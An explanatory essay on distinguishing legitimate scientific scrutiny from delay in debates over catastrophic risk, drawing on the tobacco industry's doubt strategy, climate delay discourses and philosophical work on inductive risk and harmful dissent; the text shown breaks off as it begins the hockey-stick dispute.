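# How to distinguish legitimate scrutiny from delay when debating catastrophic risk

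## What scrutiny and delay mean, and why they are hard to tell apart

In a debate about catastrophic risk, the sentence "we need more evidence before we act" can be scrutiny or delay. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm too large to repair, up to and including human extinction. Scrutiny means questioning a claim in a way that could change what a careful decision-maker believes or does. Delay means postponing action, intentionally or not, when the knowledge or options gained by waiting do not justify the harm done in the meantime. People have argued over which of the two they were hearing in disputes about tobacco, the ozone layer, climate change, HIV and pandemics, and they are now arguing over it in the dispute about artificial intelligence.

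The wording of a request for more evidence doesn't show whether it is scrutiny or delay, because someone who only wants to stall has good reason to copy a careful scientist's words. Suppose a toxicologist asks to wait for more evidence about a new solvent that forty workers handle, with an animal study due in six months. The wait is short, few people bear the risk, and the study could change the decision. Now suppose a manufacturer makes the same request about a solvent found in every household, and has done so for twenty years, asking for another study each time one is finished. Telling these requests apart requires knowing what evidence is coming, how long it will take, who bears the risk in the meantime, and whether any result would change the speaker's mind.

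### Sincerity, soundness and effect

Accusations of stalling tend to treat three questions as one: whether the speaker is sincere, whether the argument is sound, and whether it delays action. The answers can differ, as South Africa's response to HIV shows. President Thabo Mbeki sided with scientists who disputed the standard account of AIDS, and he held back antiretroviral drugs, which suppress the virus, for as long as he could. De Camargo (2026), in *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, cites an estimate of 300,000 unnecessary deaths. Outsiders cannot prove what Mbeki privately believed. Sellers of alternative remedies had money at stake, but de Camargo thinks an anti-colonial agenda may have weighed more with Mbeki, which makes him at least a plausible case of a sincere man causing lethal delay. The drug companies had an obvious financial interest in the treatment, but it worked,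 so an observer who distrusted them for that interest would have trusted the wrong side.

The philosophers Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, give a general reason not to rely too heavily on interest. Researchers who want fame or money as well as truth can pursue a wider range of lines of enquiry than researchers who want only truth, and the field may benefit. Problems plausibly arise when researchers don't care about truth at all, but that is very hard to show of any particular person, and some climate sceptics may well believe what they say. Biddle and Leuschner instead judge whether dissent is harmful by broken research standards and by who bears the risk of error. Intent, meaning purpose as observers can judge it from acts, ties and statements, is easier to establish than private motive. Even so, the clearest findings of intent that de Camargo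 describes came only after internal documents became public.

An argument can also start from something true and still go wrong. Chris Mooney (2005), in openDemocracy's *Global warming and the categorical imperative*, granted that the scientific consensus on warming might be mistaken. The UN's climate panel had called human activity the "likely" cause of most of the recent warming, meaning a 66 to 90 per cent chance. But Mooney rejected the step from the remaining doubt to inaction, since politicians always have to choose with incomplete information. He also found hardly anyone who doubted the science yet favoured cutting emissions as insurance, and he took this as a sign that political commitments lay beneath the scientific ones. Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, calls mistakes of this kind the "proof-seeking fallacy" and the "delay fallacy". Other arguments, known as delay discourses,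 accept that the problem is real and still justify doing little about it.

Sound arguments can also postpone action, and sometimes they should. Whether a particular delay would do more good than harm is a separate question from whether the person arguing for it is honest.

### False alarms and missed warnings

Someone deciding whether to act on an uncertain warning can either act against a danger that isn't real (a false alarm, or false positive) or fail to act against one that is (a missed warning, or false negative). Asking for more evidence makes a false alarm less likely, but it leaves people open to a missed warning until they stop asking and act.

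People dispute how often false alarms happen. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter for the European Environment Agency, reviews 88 alleged cases, most of them from a few books and articles complaining of needless scares. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected risk was absent. The four cases that met this test were the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks, including acid rain, and in another third the science remained unsettled. Most of the rest had led to no regulation or involved some other hazard.

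Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count does not fully support this. An unsettled case may yet prove to be a false alarm, and a list of complaints is not a sample of all precautionary rules, so four false alarms in 88 cases is not an error rate. False alarms can also do harm, as when the swine flu campaign caused some deaths. The finding is stronger evidence against the lists themselves, because their compilers were trying to show overreaction and a third of their examples turned out to be dangerous.

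### Burden of proof and inductive risk

In science, the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that an effect exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes a scientific "corpus", roughly the statements that a textbook could make without reservation. Strict entry rules guard the corpus against false positives but do little to prevent false negatives. Governments can usually rely on the corpus. But if the first toxicity tests on a substance give grounds for suspicion without proving harm, the suspicion won't enter the corpus, and a regulator who consults nothing else will miss it. Regulators therefore sometimes go straight from the data to a decision and weigh the two kinds of error for themselves, just as a suspected engine defect is enough to keep an aeroplane on the ground before anyone has proven it.

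"There is no proof" can accurately describe the state of a science and still be a poor reason to keep selling a product. A scientist who says it to describe the evidence may find a company quoting it to justify continued sales.

Richard Rudner went further in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), arguing that weighing errors is part of science itself. He argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence verifies a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be in moral terms. In his examples, we would want a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a toxic ingredient in lethal quantity, since an error could kill, but we would settle for less before accepting that a batch of machine-stamped belt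 buckles is sound. Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, with the harm that follows from each error.

Some simple arithmetic gives the idea a shape. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed warning. If action would prevent the harm, acting carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F* and not acting an expected loss of *pM*, so acting is better whenever

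*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. When a missed warning is 99 times worse, it is 1 per cent. For extinction it approaches zero, so almost any warning would pass, which is one reason some people distrust such reasoning about catastrophes. The formula also omits the option of deciding later, and with it anything a decision-maker might learn by waiting.

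One objection to Rudner is that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis and leave others to decide whether to accept it. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. That reply needs more argument, and Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to attack it. She still defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, because for practical reasons they cannot keep value judgements out of their advice. If she is right, an adviser's claim that "the evidence is not strong enough" always depends partly on a view about which mistake would be worse, and it is fair to ask the adviser to state that view.

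### How tobacco made people suspicious

Much of today's suspicion of calls for more research goes back to the tobacco industry. The first solid evidence of smoking's health risks appeared in 1950. As press coverage grew, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York and set up a joint research committee. According to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, Hill & Knowlton ran the committee for the industry from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building.

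On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, aimed at some 43 million Americans. They wrote that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities did not agree on which was to blame, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They promised money for research, a scientific director of "unimpeachable integrity" and an advisory board with no stake in the industry. Without hindsight, much of this sounds like scrutiny. Experiments on mice leave room for doubt about people, lung cancer does have more than one cause, and a worried company ought to offer to pay for research.

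But in private, the industry described doubt as a strategy. Brown & Williamson, one of the sponsors of the 1954 advertisement, wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 document that recommended doubt as a means of establishing a controversy. The passage, reproduced in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, also refers to putting across "the real facts about smoking and health", so one could argue about what the writer believed. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a public relations man at the industry's Tobacco Institute, summed up nearly twenty years of work in a memo to the institute's president. He called it a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", along with encouraging research as the only way to resolve the question, according to SourceWatch. In 2006 the American judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had known many of the facts about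 their product for 50 years or more, according to excerpts from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

A newspaper reader in 1954 had none of this evidence. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) dates the first leak of a few thousand internal documents to 1994 and the release of millions more to 1998. Proof of intent took forty years, far longer than a decision about smoking could sensibly wait. Tobacco may not have been the first industry to work this way. Sugar producers set up a research foundation to fund work that favoured them in 1943, eleven years before the tobacco committee hired its first scientific director, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

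In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Oreskes and Conway argue that the method then spread to other subjects. They followed a small group of physicists, including Fred Singer and Frederick Seitz, who rose to influence during the Cold War and later disputed the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole, second-hand smoke and climate change. In a 1987 newspaper article on ozone, for example, Singer wrote that nobody had proved that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators, were responsible for the ozone losses, and that skin cancer has many causes, including viruses and diet. Oreskes and Conway concede that there was not yet definitive proof against CFCs when he wrote, but they object that the other causes of cancer were irrelevant, since ozone loss would add to the cancers those already caused. Singer kept up the argument after governments had agreed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty restricting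 CFCs. Oreskes and Conway reply that the science was indeed incomplete, but that the treaty allowed for this because governments could adjust it as they learned more.

Money does not fully explain the group's actions. The Tobacco Institute funded a report by Singer on second-hand smoke, but Oreskes (2015), in *From nuclear winter to climate change*, gives great weight to political conviction, especially the fear that each new regulation would bring the state further into private life. If she is right, the men may have been sincere in their politics while presenting a dispute about government as one about evidence. Oreskes says that reopening a debate is always legitimate when there are new data.

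*Merchants of Doubt* has been influential, with over 8,900 citations according to the climate scholar Hulme's *My 2010 'Climate Book of the Year'*, which also gathers objections to the book. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen interviewed many of the scientists it discusses and found that a good number were physicists or empiricists, inclined by training to question computer models. The sociologist Brian Wynne argued that doubt is such an effective weapon partly because people habitually base divisive political decisions on science. Reiner Grundmann, another reviewer, thought the book oversimplified how evidence becomes policy. His point matters for judging how much effect the contrarians had, because governments might have moved slowly on climate without them. Oreskes herself lists inertia and vested interests among the causes.

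The tobacco history is a good reason to be suspicious when the same few people dispute one finding after another, mostly outside their own fields and always in opposition to regulation. It is a much weaker reason to suspect a stranger who asks for more research once.

### When there is no earlier case

Tobacco was an easy case in one respect, because smokers fell ill in numbers that epidemiologists could count and compare with those of non-smokers, so evidence accumulated during the years of argument. Airbags are a similar case on a smaller scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how engineers tested them in laboratories with dummies of many sizes, how the airbags still injured people on the road, and how engineers made them safer by studying those accidents. In both cases the harm occurred gradually, so people could learn from the early illnesses and injuries.

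Evidence about a catastrophe that happens only once does not build up gradually. Rudner's example was the first atomic bomb. He wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form. They had no earlier detonations to count. They could calculate and check each other's calculations, but they could confirm the danger by observation only if the disaster happened.

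A person who asks for proof of a catastrophic risk may be setting a condition that nobody can meet in time, however honestly they ask. A warning about such a risk cannot be tested against past cases, and another quiet year does not refute it, so someone who is mistaken can keep issuing it for decades. Asking for scrutiny is therefore most reasonable in the disputes where delay could do the most harm. Internal papers like those that exposed the tobacco companies might exist in such a dispute too, but if they took forty years to surface, they would be too late to help anyone decide what to do.

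## The view that delay shows in the argument and the speaker

Anyone trying to recognise delay as it happens must rely on public evidence, chiefly the argument and the speaker's record. Researchers who study climate politics have tried to develop a method for doing this because opponents of climate policy have mostly moved from denying that the planet is warming to disputing what anyone should do about it. A fact-checker can answer a claim that temperatures have not risen, but a claim that a carbon tax would be unfair is harder to handle because it may be sincere and correct.

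### Twelve arguments for doing little

In *Discourses of climate delay* (2020), Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues collected twelve arguments for delaying climate action used by people who accept that climate change is real. Lamb and colleagues grouped the arguments by which of four questions the speaker answers "no" to.

| Question | Group | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility to act? | Redirect responsibility | Individualism (consumers should change their habits); whataboutism (others emit more); the "free rider" excuse (others will exploit whoever goes first) |
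| Are transformative changes necessary? | Push non-transformative solutions | Technological optimism (inventions will solve it); fossil fuel solutionism (the industry is part of the answer); all talk, little action (we already lead the world); no sticks, just carrots (voluntary measures only) |
| Is cutting emissions desirable, given the costs? | Emphasise the downsides | Appeal to social justice (ordinary people will pay); appeal to well-being (living standards depend on fossil fuels); policy perfectionism (go slowly or lose public support) |
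| Is it still possible? | Surrender | Change is impossible (society cannot reorganise itself so far); doomism (it is too late) |

*How 'discourses of delay' are used to slow climate action* (Lamb, 2020) illustrates the first group with the German party AfD, which argued that even if Germany made all its planned emissions cuts, the world would be at most 0.000653°C cooler. Even if the arithmetic is right, most countries could say something similar, and if they all acted on it, none of them would cut anything. The example of technological optimism is Matt Hancock, then Britain's health secretary, who said that people shouldn't fly less, because electric planes might arrive before long. Robert Jenrick, a Treasury minister, emphasised the downsides when he objected that an aviation tax would "hammer hard-working families". Lamb and colleagues reply that the tax would be among the most progressive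 green taxes, with richer people bearing more of it. Their example of surrender is a New Yorker opinion article whose writer thought that preparing for a climate apocalypse meant admitting that nobody could prevent it.

The ten authors started the list from their own observations as social scientists, then refined it using written testimony on climate and energy bills submitted to the Massachusetts legislature between 2013 and 2018, and news and other media from Germany, Britain, Norway and the United States. They don't claim the list is complete, and they leave it to later research to find out who uses each argument, how often, and whether it changes policy. The method is enough to show that these arguments occur. Anyone using the list as a test would also need an estimate of how often honest objectors use the same words, which the method doesn't provide.

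Lamb and colleagues grant that the arguments for delay often contain partial truths and that people may offer them in good faith. They did not set out to judge motives, and Lamb writes of statements with the "purpose, or effect" of limiting action. A sincere person can therefore use a delay discourse, so identifying one doesn't show whether the speaker is stalling.

They do suggest how to tell when a legitimate concern has become an argument for delay. They ask whether a speaker who appeals to social justice, for instance, also mentions the injustice of leaving climate change alone, or the better health and new jobs that a transition might bring. Someone who mentions only the short-term costs is, on their account, arguing for delay. A listener can check this on the spot, without knowing who pays the speaker. The check works well on David O'Donnell of the Massachusetts Petroleum Council, who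 testified that if fossil fuel use ended tomorrow, tractors would run dry and people would starve. That is probably true, but it is a poor objection to an orderly transition. The check works less well on a union official with three minutes at a hearing, who will naturally talk about the members' jobs and leave public health to someone else.

### Honest critics and well-meaning advocates

Pflieger and De Pryck (2023), in *Contextualizing discourses of climate delay*, object that the meaning of an argument depends on who makes it and to whom. An oil-producing country may praise new technology as an excuse to keep investing in oil, while a country carrying out a vast programme to cut emissions may praise it in almost the same words. Someone who raises the effect of a climate policy on poor communities may want to stop the policy or to make an ambitious version of it workable. Pflieger and De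 Pryck fear that a category as broad as "delay" could let people dismiss any critical analysis of climate policy just by labelling it.

They also point out that many of the examples come from rich countries, and from right-leaning politicians and vested interests. This casts doubt on Lamb and colleagues' claim that the same discourses recur across speakers and settings. It also suggests that readers may find the examples convincing partly because they already distrust the people quoted. Without his name attached, Hancock's remark about electric planes could have come from an engineer who builds them.

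Rhodes and Kulin (2026), in *Beyond denial*, treated the twelve discourses as beliefs that ordinary citizens might also hold. They presented the discourses, in 48 wordings, to a representative sample of 1,580 people in the United States. A person who picked up such a belief from an advertisement may repeat it only because it seems true.

Advocates of strong action can also cause delay. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, adds three of their arguments to the list: accepting only transformational change, belittling emissions targets, and concentrating on adaptation to a warmer world. Stern finds two of these in the paper by Lamb and colleagues, which warned that small steps crowd out large ones. Stern answers that an early cut is worth more than a later one because greenhouse gases stay in the air so long, and that small steps sometimes lead to large ones, as the gradual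 spread of local solar power has begun to do. Whether modest measures displace ambitious ones is an empirical question, and a campaigner who assumes they do may block the only measure on offer. Stern was a friendly critic who had worked with three of the paper's authors and called their catalogue very useful.

Pflieger and De Pryck propose studying the speaker's interests, allies and ideology. That would help with the oil-producing country, but not with Stern's campaigners, whose interests and intentions all support cutting emissions. Finding their mistake requires knowledge of energy systems and politics.

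### Six questions about the speaker

Lamb later largely accepted that intent and context matter. But most people who meet an argument in a newspaper or a meeting cannot fully study the speaker's allies and ideology, so Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, looked for simpler guides. They define intent as an observer's judgement, based on what someone says and the context, about whether that person is spreading climate misinformation on purpose. They count misleading selection and omission as misinformation, as well as false statements. The definition is slightly odd because it places intent in the observer's assessment and not in the speaker, but it reflects what observers have to go on. Lamb and Mattila advise rating intent as unlikely, more likely or highly likely instead of giving a verdict.

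Lamb and Mattila looked at how other researchers had judged intent. They went through articles on Google Scholar, up to March 2024, that cited either the 2020 paper or a related classification of contrarian climate claims. They kept those that studied climate policy using a stated form of discourse analysis, the systematic study of the ideas, metaphors and storylines in what people say. Few of the researchers discussed intent openly. Many judged it implicitly by choosing to study oil companies, industry groups or far-right parties. Those who did discuss it usually looked at interests, behaviour and track record. Lamb and Mattila added three more signs.

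| Question | Where it comes from | What might count as a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Would climate policy harm the speaker's material interests? | The review | An oil company funds the speaker's think tank |
| Does the speaker oppose climate action in practice, or act against their own words? | The review | A company advertises wind power and invests in oil |
| Has the speaker repeatedly made contrarian claims before? | The review | Years of denying that people are warming the planet |
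| Does the speaker make many delay claims close together? | Lamb and Mattila's proposal | A string of weak objections, too many to answer |
| Does the speaker leave it unclear whether ambitious action is needed? | Lamb and Mattila's proposal | Attacks on every policy, with no alternative |
| Is the setting professional? | Lamb and Mattila's proposal | An advertisement or a media appearance |

Behaviour can provide the best evidence. Researchers showed that ExxonMobil had discussed the causes and risks of climate change internally while playing them down in public, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake. But they needed the company's internal papers to show this, and such papers, like the tobacco memos, may come out too late. Votes, investments and signatures on public declarations are available sooner.

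A speaker's track record can be hard to interpret. Someone who once denied global warming and now says only that the remedies cost too much may have changed their tactics or their mind. Lamb and Mattila found just one study that followed particular people or organisations through such a shift, and one of its cases had instead moved from delay to denial.

Their own three proposals are plausible but less well supported, and nobody seems to have tested them. They suggest density from experience, and no study in their review had examined it. On ambiguity, they argue that a speaker who doesn't want to undermine climate policy can always say so. They mention two studies of inconsistent policy positions that may be relevant, including one on far-right parties that support local environmental measures but oppose climate policy. They argue that professional setting matters because politicians and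 public relations people choose their words carefully and have the resources to know what effect those words will have.

The three questions from the review have not passed a test either. The review shows that researchers use these signs, but not that the signs are reliable. Testing their reliability would mean counting how often each sign appeared among speakers whose purposes later became known and among a comparison group of honest objectors, and Lamb and Mattila report no such count.

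The comparison group matters because a sign is only informative if it is more common among people who are stalling than among people who are not. In the usual arithmetic of evidence,

odds after a yes = odds before × (share of stallers who get a yes / share of honest objectors who get a yes).

Suppose that 90 per cent of the stallers at a parliamentary hearing and 60 per cent of the honest objectors are professional communicators. Learning that a speaker is a professional communicator then multiplies the odds that the speaker is stalling by 1.5, which would move an observer from 50 per cent suspicion to 60. These figures are invented, but the real ratio at a hearing could well be as small.

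Lamb and Mattila advise counting how many of the six questions get a yes. They write that one yes may leave room for doubt, while a large number should make it hard to believe in the speaker's good faith. But a single fact can produce several yeses. A coal company's lobbyist has an interest, a record of opposition and a professional platform all because of the job, so counting them separately exaggerates what an observer has learned. Suppose also that the union official comes from a mining town, has campaigned for years against an early closure date and says so on television. The official could get four or more yeses and still be right that the closure plan offers the town nothing. Lamb and Mattila say that nobody should use the idea of climate delay to stifle the concerns of people whom a policy affects, but they don't explain how someone adding up the answers would avoid doing so.

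### Checking facts, logic and intent

Lamb and Mattila compare their approach with two older ones. One is fact-checking, which means comparing a claim with what people can verify and publishing the correction. This would work for Jenrick's remark about hard-working families, because economists can work out who would pay an aviation tax. Fact-checking is less useful when people disagree about values or the future, as they usually do over policy. For example, facts alone can't settle how much one generation should give up to protect the next. But fact-checkers can sometimes rule out an option because it would be too slow or too expensive to meet a given target.

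Others break an argument into premises and a conclusion and look for a flaw in the logic, often with a list of five techniques of denial. These are fake experts (people presented as authorities who lack the relevant knowledge), logical fallacies, impossible expectations (demands for a certainty that science cannot give), cherry picking (using only the data that support a claim) and conspiracy theories. John Cook and colleagues used the list in 2018 to argue that logic alone can refute many claims made by climate deniers. This method is good at exposing unstated premises, and readers can apply it without being specialists in climate policy.

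This view works badly on hedged claims. Lamb and Mattila contrast "carbon taxes do not work" with "the evidence that carbon taxes work is limited and uncertain". A critic can refute the blunt version with one carbon tax that worked. The hedged version may be true and contains no fallacy, yet it may well leave a listener believing that carbon taxes do not work. This is a serious weakness when trying to tell scrutiny from delay, because a request for more evidence is nearly always a hedged claim. The tobacco companies made such a claim in 1954 when they said there was "no proof", and any honest scientist makes one when summarizing a young field.

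"Impossible expectations" is also harder to apply to a catastrophe that can happen only once, because even an honest request for proof may be impossible to meet.

Judging intent can work for hedged claims, since a hedge does not hide who is paying for the advertisement. But Lamb and Mattila admit that the judgement is subjective and imprecise, that speakers often conceal their interests on purpose, and that accusing someone of bad faith is serious. They also concede that asking about intent presupposes that the person is spreading misinformation, and tests only whether they are doing it deliberately. Six yes answers would therefore not show that an argument is wrong. Somebody has to examine the argument first, which is the harder task when a hedged claim concerns an uncertain policy.

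Some researchers do not consider intent. *Mapping Emerging Climate Misinformation Playbooks in the Global South* (2026) uses "misinformation" for both honest error and deliberate deception, because it analyses content and does not try to infer the motives of the people who produced it. This is sensible when there is a lot of material to classify and no way to investigate each source, but it means the results cannot support an accusation against anybody.

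### When the danger itself is in dispute

Lamb and Mattila's question about ambiguity is whether a speaker leaves room for doubt about the need for ambitious climate action. They count it against a speaker who does, because they think people who discuss climate change in public have a duty to leave no doubt about whether to act. Anyone who asks this question has assumed that the need exists.

There is a good case for the assumption when the subject is climate change, because the great majority of climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet and decades of measurements support them. How ambitious the response should be is a separate question that depends partly on values, and Lamb and Mattila say that their approach does not presuppose a correct climate policy. They could defend the ambiguity question by saying that it rules out only arguments about whether to act, so people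 can still argue about how. That defence is reasonable when the danger is well established.

The defence fails when people are still arguing about whether there is a danger. An American doctor who doubted in 1976 that the country needed mass vaccination against swine flu would have left plenty of ambiguity about the need for ambitious action, and the campaign was one of the few false alarms that Hansen and Tickner confirmed. The same goes for a computer scientist today who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely. Neither could pass the question without changing their opinion, so it measures whether people agree with the warning, not whether they are stalling. An AI enthusiast could write a similar question that marks down anyone who leaves room for doubt about the need to build AI quickly.

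Other questions on the list have a milder form of the problem. To count "contrarian" claims in someone's past, or "delay" claims in a speech, an observer must first decide which claims those are, and in an open dispute the two sides disagree about that. Material interests, a gap between words and deeds, and professional setting work better in such a dispute because an observer can look for them without knowing who is right, provided they also look for them among the people giving the warning. In the debate over AI, each side already makes accusations about the other's money and motives.

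The ambiguity question could perhaps be revised to ask whether a speaker has said what evidence would change their mind and when it could arrive, instead of whether they accept the need for action. The doctor of 1976 could have answered by naming a number of new cases. People who issue warnings can answer it too. A staller could invent an answer, but once it is on record, others can hold the staller to it. A manufacturer who keeps asking for one more study would soon run out of answers.

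### Critics who ask scientists for their data

Scientists face a smaller version of the problem when a stranger writes to question their work. In 2016 the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and the climate scientist Michael Mann, who had both suffered years of abuse, wrote guidelines on such challenges with Nicholas Brown and Harris Friedman, who had been critics themselves. Brown had heard about a much-cited psychology finding on a part-time course and doubted it. He wrote to Friedman, an academic he had never met, and they helped show that the finding was wrong. The journal at first told them they were eight years too late to comment, but it eventually published their critique.

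*Hard to Handle* (ClimateDenierRoundup, 2016), a guest post on a site that campaigns against climate disinformation, summarises the guidelines. They advise members of the public to follow Brown's example by finding expert help, going through scientific channels and staying respectful. Scientists should be polite and assume good faith, but remember that a correspondent may publish their emails or be using a false identity (a "sock puppet"). They should share data freely unless doing so would expose the people they studied. Repeated requests for private messages, unfinished drafts or raw data are more likely to come from trolls. The four authors also hold that denial tends to involve conspiracy theories and attacks on scientists, and that deniers avoid peer review, in which other experts check work before publication.

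On this view, doubting climate science does not by itself make someone a denier. Brown and Friedman were not fully convinced that the most complex climate models were sound enough to guide major policy for decades ahead, and Lewandowsky and Mann wrote the article with them despite disagreeing. The guidelines concern how people conduct a dispute. Good conduct of Brown's kind takes time, however. A finding in psychology could wait until a journal reversed its decision, but someone who has found a flaw in an urgent warning, or has an urgent warning to give, may not be able to wait.

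An act such as requesting raw data can reveal little on its own about whether its purpose is scrutiny or delay. Re-analysing someone else's data is a standard way to find errors, but the tobacco industry also did it, with biased methods, to defend its products.

In the same year Lewandowsky and Dorothy Bishop, also a psychologist, published a list of "red flags" in the journal *Nature*, covering ten areas, to help separate scrutiny from harassment. Some of the flags apply to researchers as well as critics. For example, both should worry a reader if they work outside their own expertise or promote work that has not been peer reviewed. In Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Transparency and Scrutiny vs. Harassment and Intimidation*, Lewandowsky describes the principle as symmetry. If researchers have to declare conflicts of interest, so should the people who ask for their data, and if researchers should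 register their analysis plans in advance, so should anyone re-analysing the results. He adds that the flags are not definite criteria.

Pearce, Hartley and Nerlich (2016), in *Reviewing the evidence on transparency in science*, complain that Lewandowsky and Bishop gave no evidence for how they chose the ten areas. Lewandowsky and Bishop's article grew out of a Royal Society meeting at which scientists described harassment, and Pearce, who attended, thought the range of speakers was narrow. Pearce and colleagues particularly criticize the flag about expertise, because nobody has said where one field of expertise ends and another begins. They cite a dispute over ovary removal, in which medical experts played down side effects that women who had undergone the operation described in online comments. The women turned out to be right, but a reader who applied the flag would have trusted the experts.

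The statistician Andrew Gelman liked much of the list but objected to it on different grounds. In *Will transparency damage science?* (2016), he saw nothing wrong with promoting important work before peer review, so long as the researchers publish exactly what they did. He also had no objection to anonymous critics, since others can check a reported calculation error without knowing who found it. He noted that Lewandowsky and Bishop had listed personal attacks and sock puppets as red flags only for critics, although the researcher John Lott had used a sock puppet to defend his own work.

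Gelman's approach makes the speaker irrelevant wherever outsiders can check the claim. Lewandowsky at first agrees that a critic's motives don't matter, because other scientists can find and correct any flaws that ideology has introduced into a re-analysis. But he adds that in a political dispute the correction may come too late. People are unlikely to demand action while they believe that scientists disagree, so a bad re-analysis can delay a law even if experts eventually refute it. He finds no easy solution. Much depends on how quickly others can check the claim. Gelman's rule is clearly better for an arithmetical slip, which might take an afternoon to check. Checking a disputed forecast of catastrophe might take years, and in the meantime people will go on judging the speaker because they have little else to judge.

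Observers can see one sign of delay only by comparing several disputes. In 2025 the White House issued a report on restoring "gold standard science", with requirements such as reproducibility, transparency and freedom from conflicts of interest. Few scientists would object to any of them. Bishop, who blogs as deevybee, called the report a clever move and objected, in the title of *Gold standard science isn't gold standard if it's applied selectively* (2025), to applying such rules to only some research. Observers can check for this selectivity by finding out whether a person who demands very strong evidence for one claim has accepted much weaker evidence for others where an error would do as much harm. They can do this without settling who is right about the danger or knowing anyone's motives.

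## The view that dissent goes wrong when it breaks standards and shifts risk

Biddle and Leuschner also focus on standards, but they ask whether a critic's own research meets them. They want to separate dissent that helps science from dissent that holds it back, without judging anyone's sincerity. They start with a case where many people sense that something is wrong but find it hard to say what.

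In July 2006 two researchers at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that took donations from ExxonMobil, wrote to the climate scientist Steve Schroeder. They offered 10,000 dollars for an essay connected with the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. Biddle and Leuschner describe the money as a reward for results that contradict the IPCC, much as the press had. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Scientists offered cash to dispute climate study* (2007), the think tank was paying people "to undermine" the report.

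The letter itself, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Did AEI Seek to Buy Climate Scientists?* reproduces in full, is milder. The AEI researchers called the IPCC resistant to reasonable criticism, but they asked Schroeder only which parts of climate modelling had enough predictive value to guide policy and which had less. AEI's president, Christopher DeMuth, wrote in a memo to staff that Harvard and other institutions also pay outside researchers for commissioned work. Schroeder declined because he worried that his essay would appear beside "off-the-wall ideas" and that others could misuse even a reasonable report, though he didn't expect AEI to skew his results.

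Biddle and Leuschner judge the offer by the research and its likely effects, rather than by the motives behind it. As they understand it, AEI wanted a particular result, but scientists often want one too. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that researchers who share an established framework usually know roughly how an experiment should turn out, and suspect their own work first when it turns out otherwise. This helps them, because they would make no progress if they abandoned a good theory after every odd result. Biddle and Leuschner don't treat the financial interest as the fault either, because they think mixed motives can benefit a field.

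### Four conditions for harmful dissent

Biddle and Leuschner propose that dissent from a hypothesis *H* is harmful to knowledge if all of the following are true:

1. Wrongly rejecting *H* would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The research behind the objection violates established conventional standards.
3. That research is intolerant of producer risks, and the public runs greater risks as a result.
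4. Different parties, for the most part, bear the two kinds of risk.

Let *H* be the claim that people are warming the planet. If governments wrongly reject it, floods, droughts and rising seas will do severe harm, especially to developing countries and future generations. A conventional standard is a working rule shared by a research community, such as a rule for choosing laboratory animals. Producer risk is the harm to industry if people accept *H* and it is false, such as an oil company's lost sales. Public risk is the harm, mainly to everyone else, if people reject *H* and it is true. Researchers are intolerant of producer risk at the public's expense when they design a study that will seldom raise a false alarm but often miss a real danger. A company has a reason to prefer missed warnings to false alarms if missed warnings harm its neighbours and false alarms harm the company.

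Dissent that meets all four conditions is harmful, on this account, but dissent that meets only some of them may still be harmful for other reasons. Failing a condition therefore doesn't show that dissent is harmless. Biddle and Leuschner also limit the claim to societies organised as ours are now, with think tanks and newspapers ready to spread work that suits an industry. Equally careless research attacking Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative would be bad science, but it would hardly slow physics down, because no industry would lose money if Einstein were right and no legislature would summon physicists to defend him.

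A later critique, *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, instead treats skewed science and effective publicity as the core of harmful dissent, and severe consequences and outside agendas as circumstances that facilitate it. This fits the Einstein example well, since the physicists are protected because nobody would bother to publicise the attack.

Biddle and Leuschner conclude that nothing was necessarily wrong with AEI's offer, but that an offer rewarding only contrary results would probably attract skewed research, which others would then use against climate scientists. The prediction of skewed research depends on their description of the offer, but the letter to Schroeder did not limit the offer to contrary results. Schroeder's reason for refusing supports the prediction that others would use the research against climate scientists.

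### The hockey-stick dispute

Their main example is the "hockey stick", a graph of past temperatures in the northern hemisphere that the American climate scientists Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published in 1998 and extended in 1999. Thermometer records go back only about 150 years, so the three scientists estimated earlier temperatures from tree rings and other natural records. The line stays fairly level for centuries, then turns sharply upwards in the twentieth century. The IPCC displayed the graph prominently in 2001.

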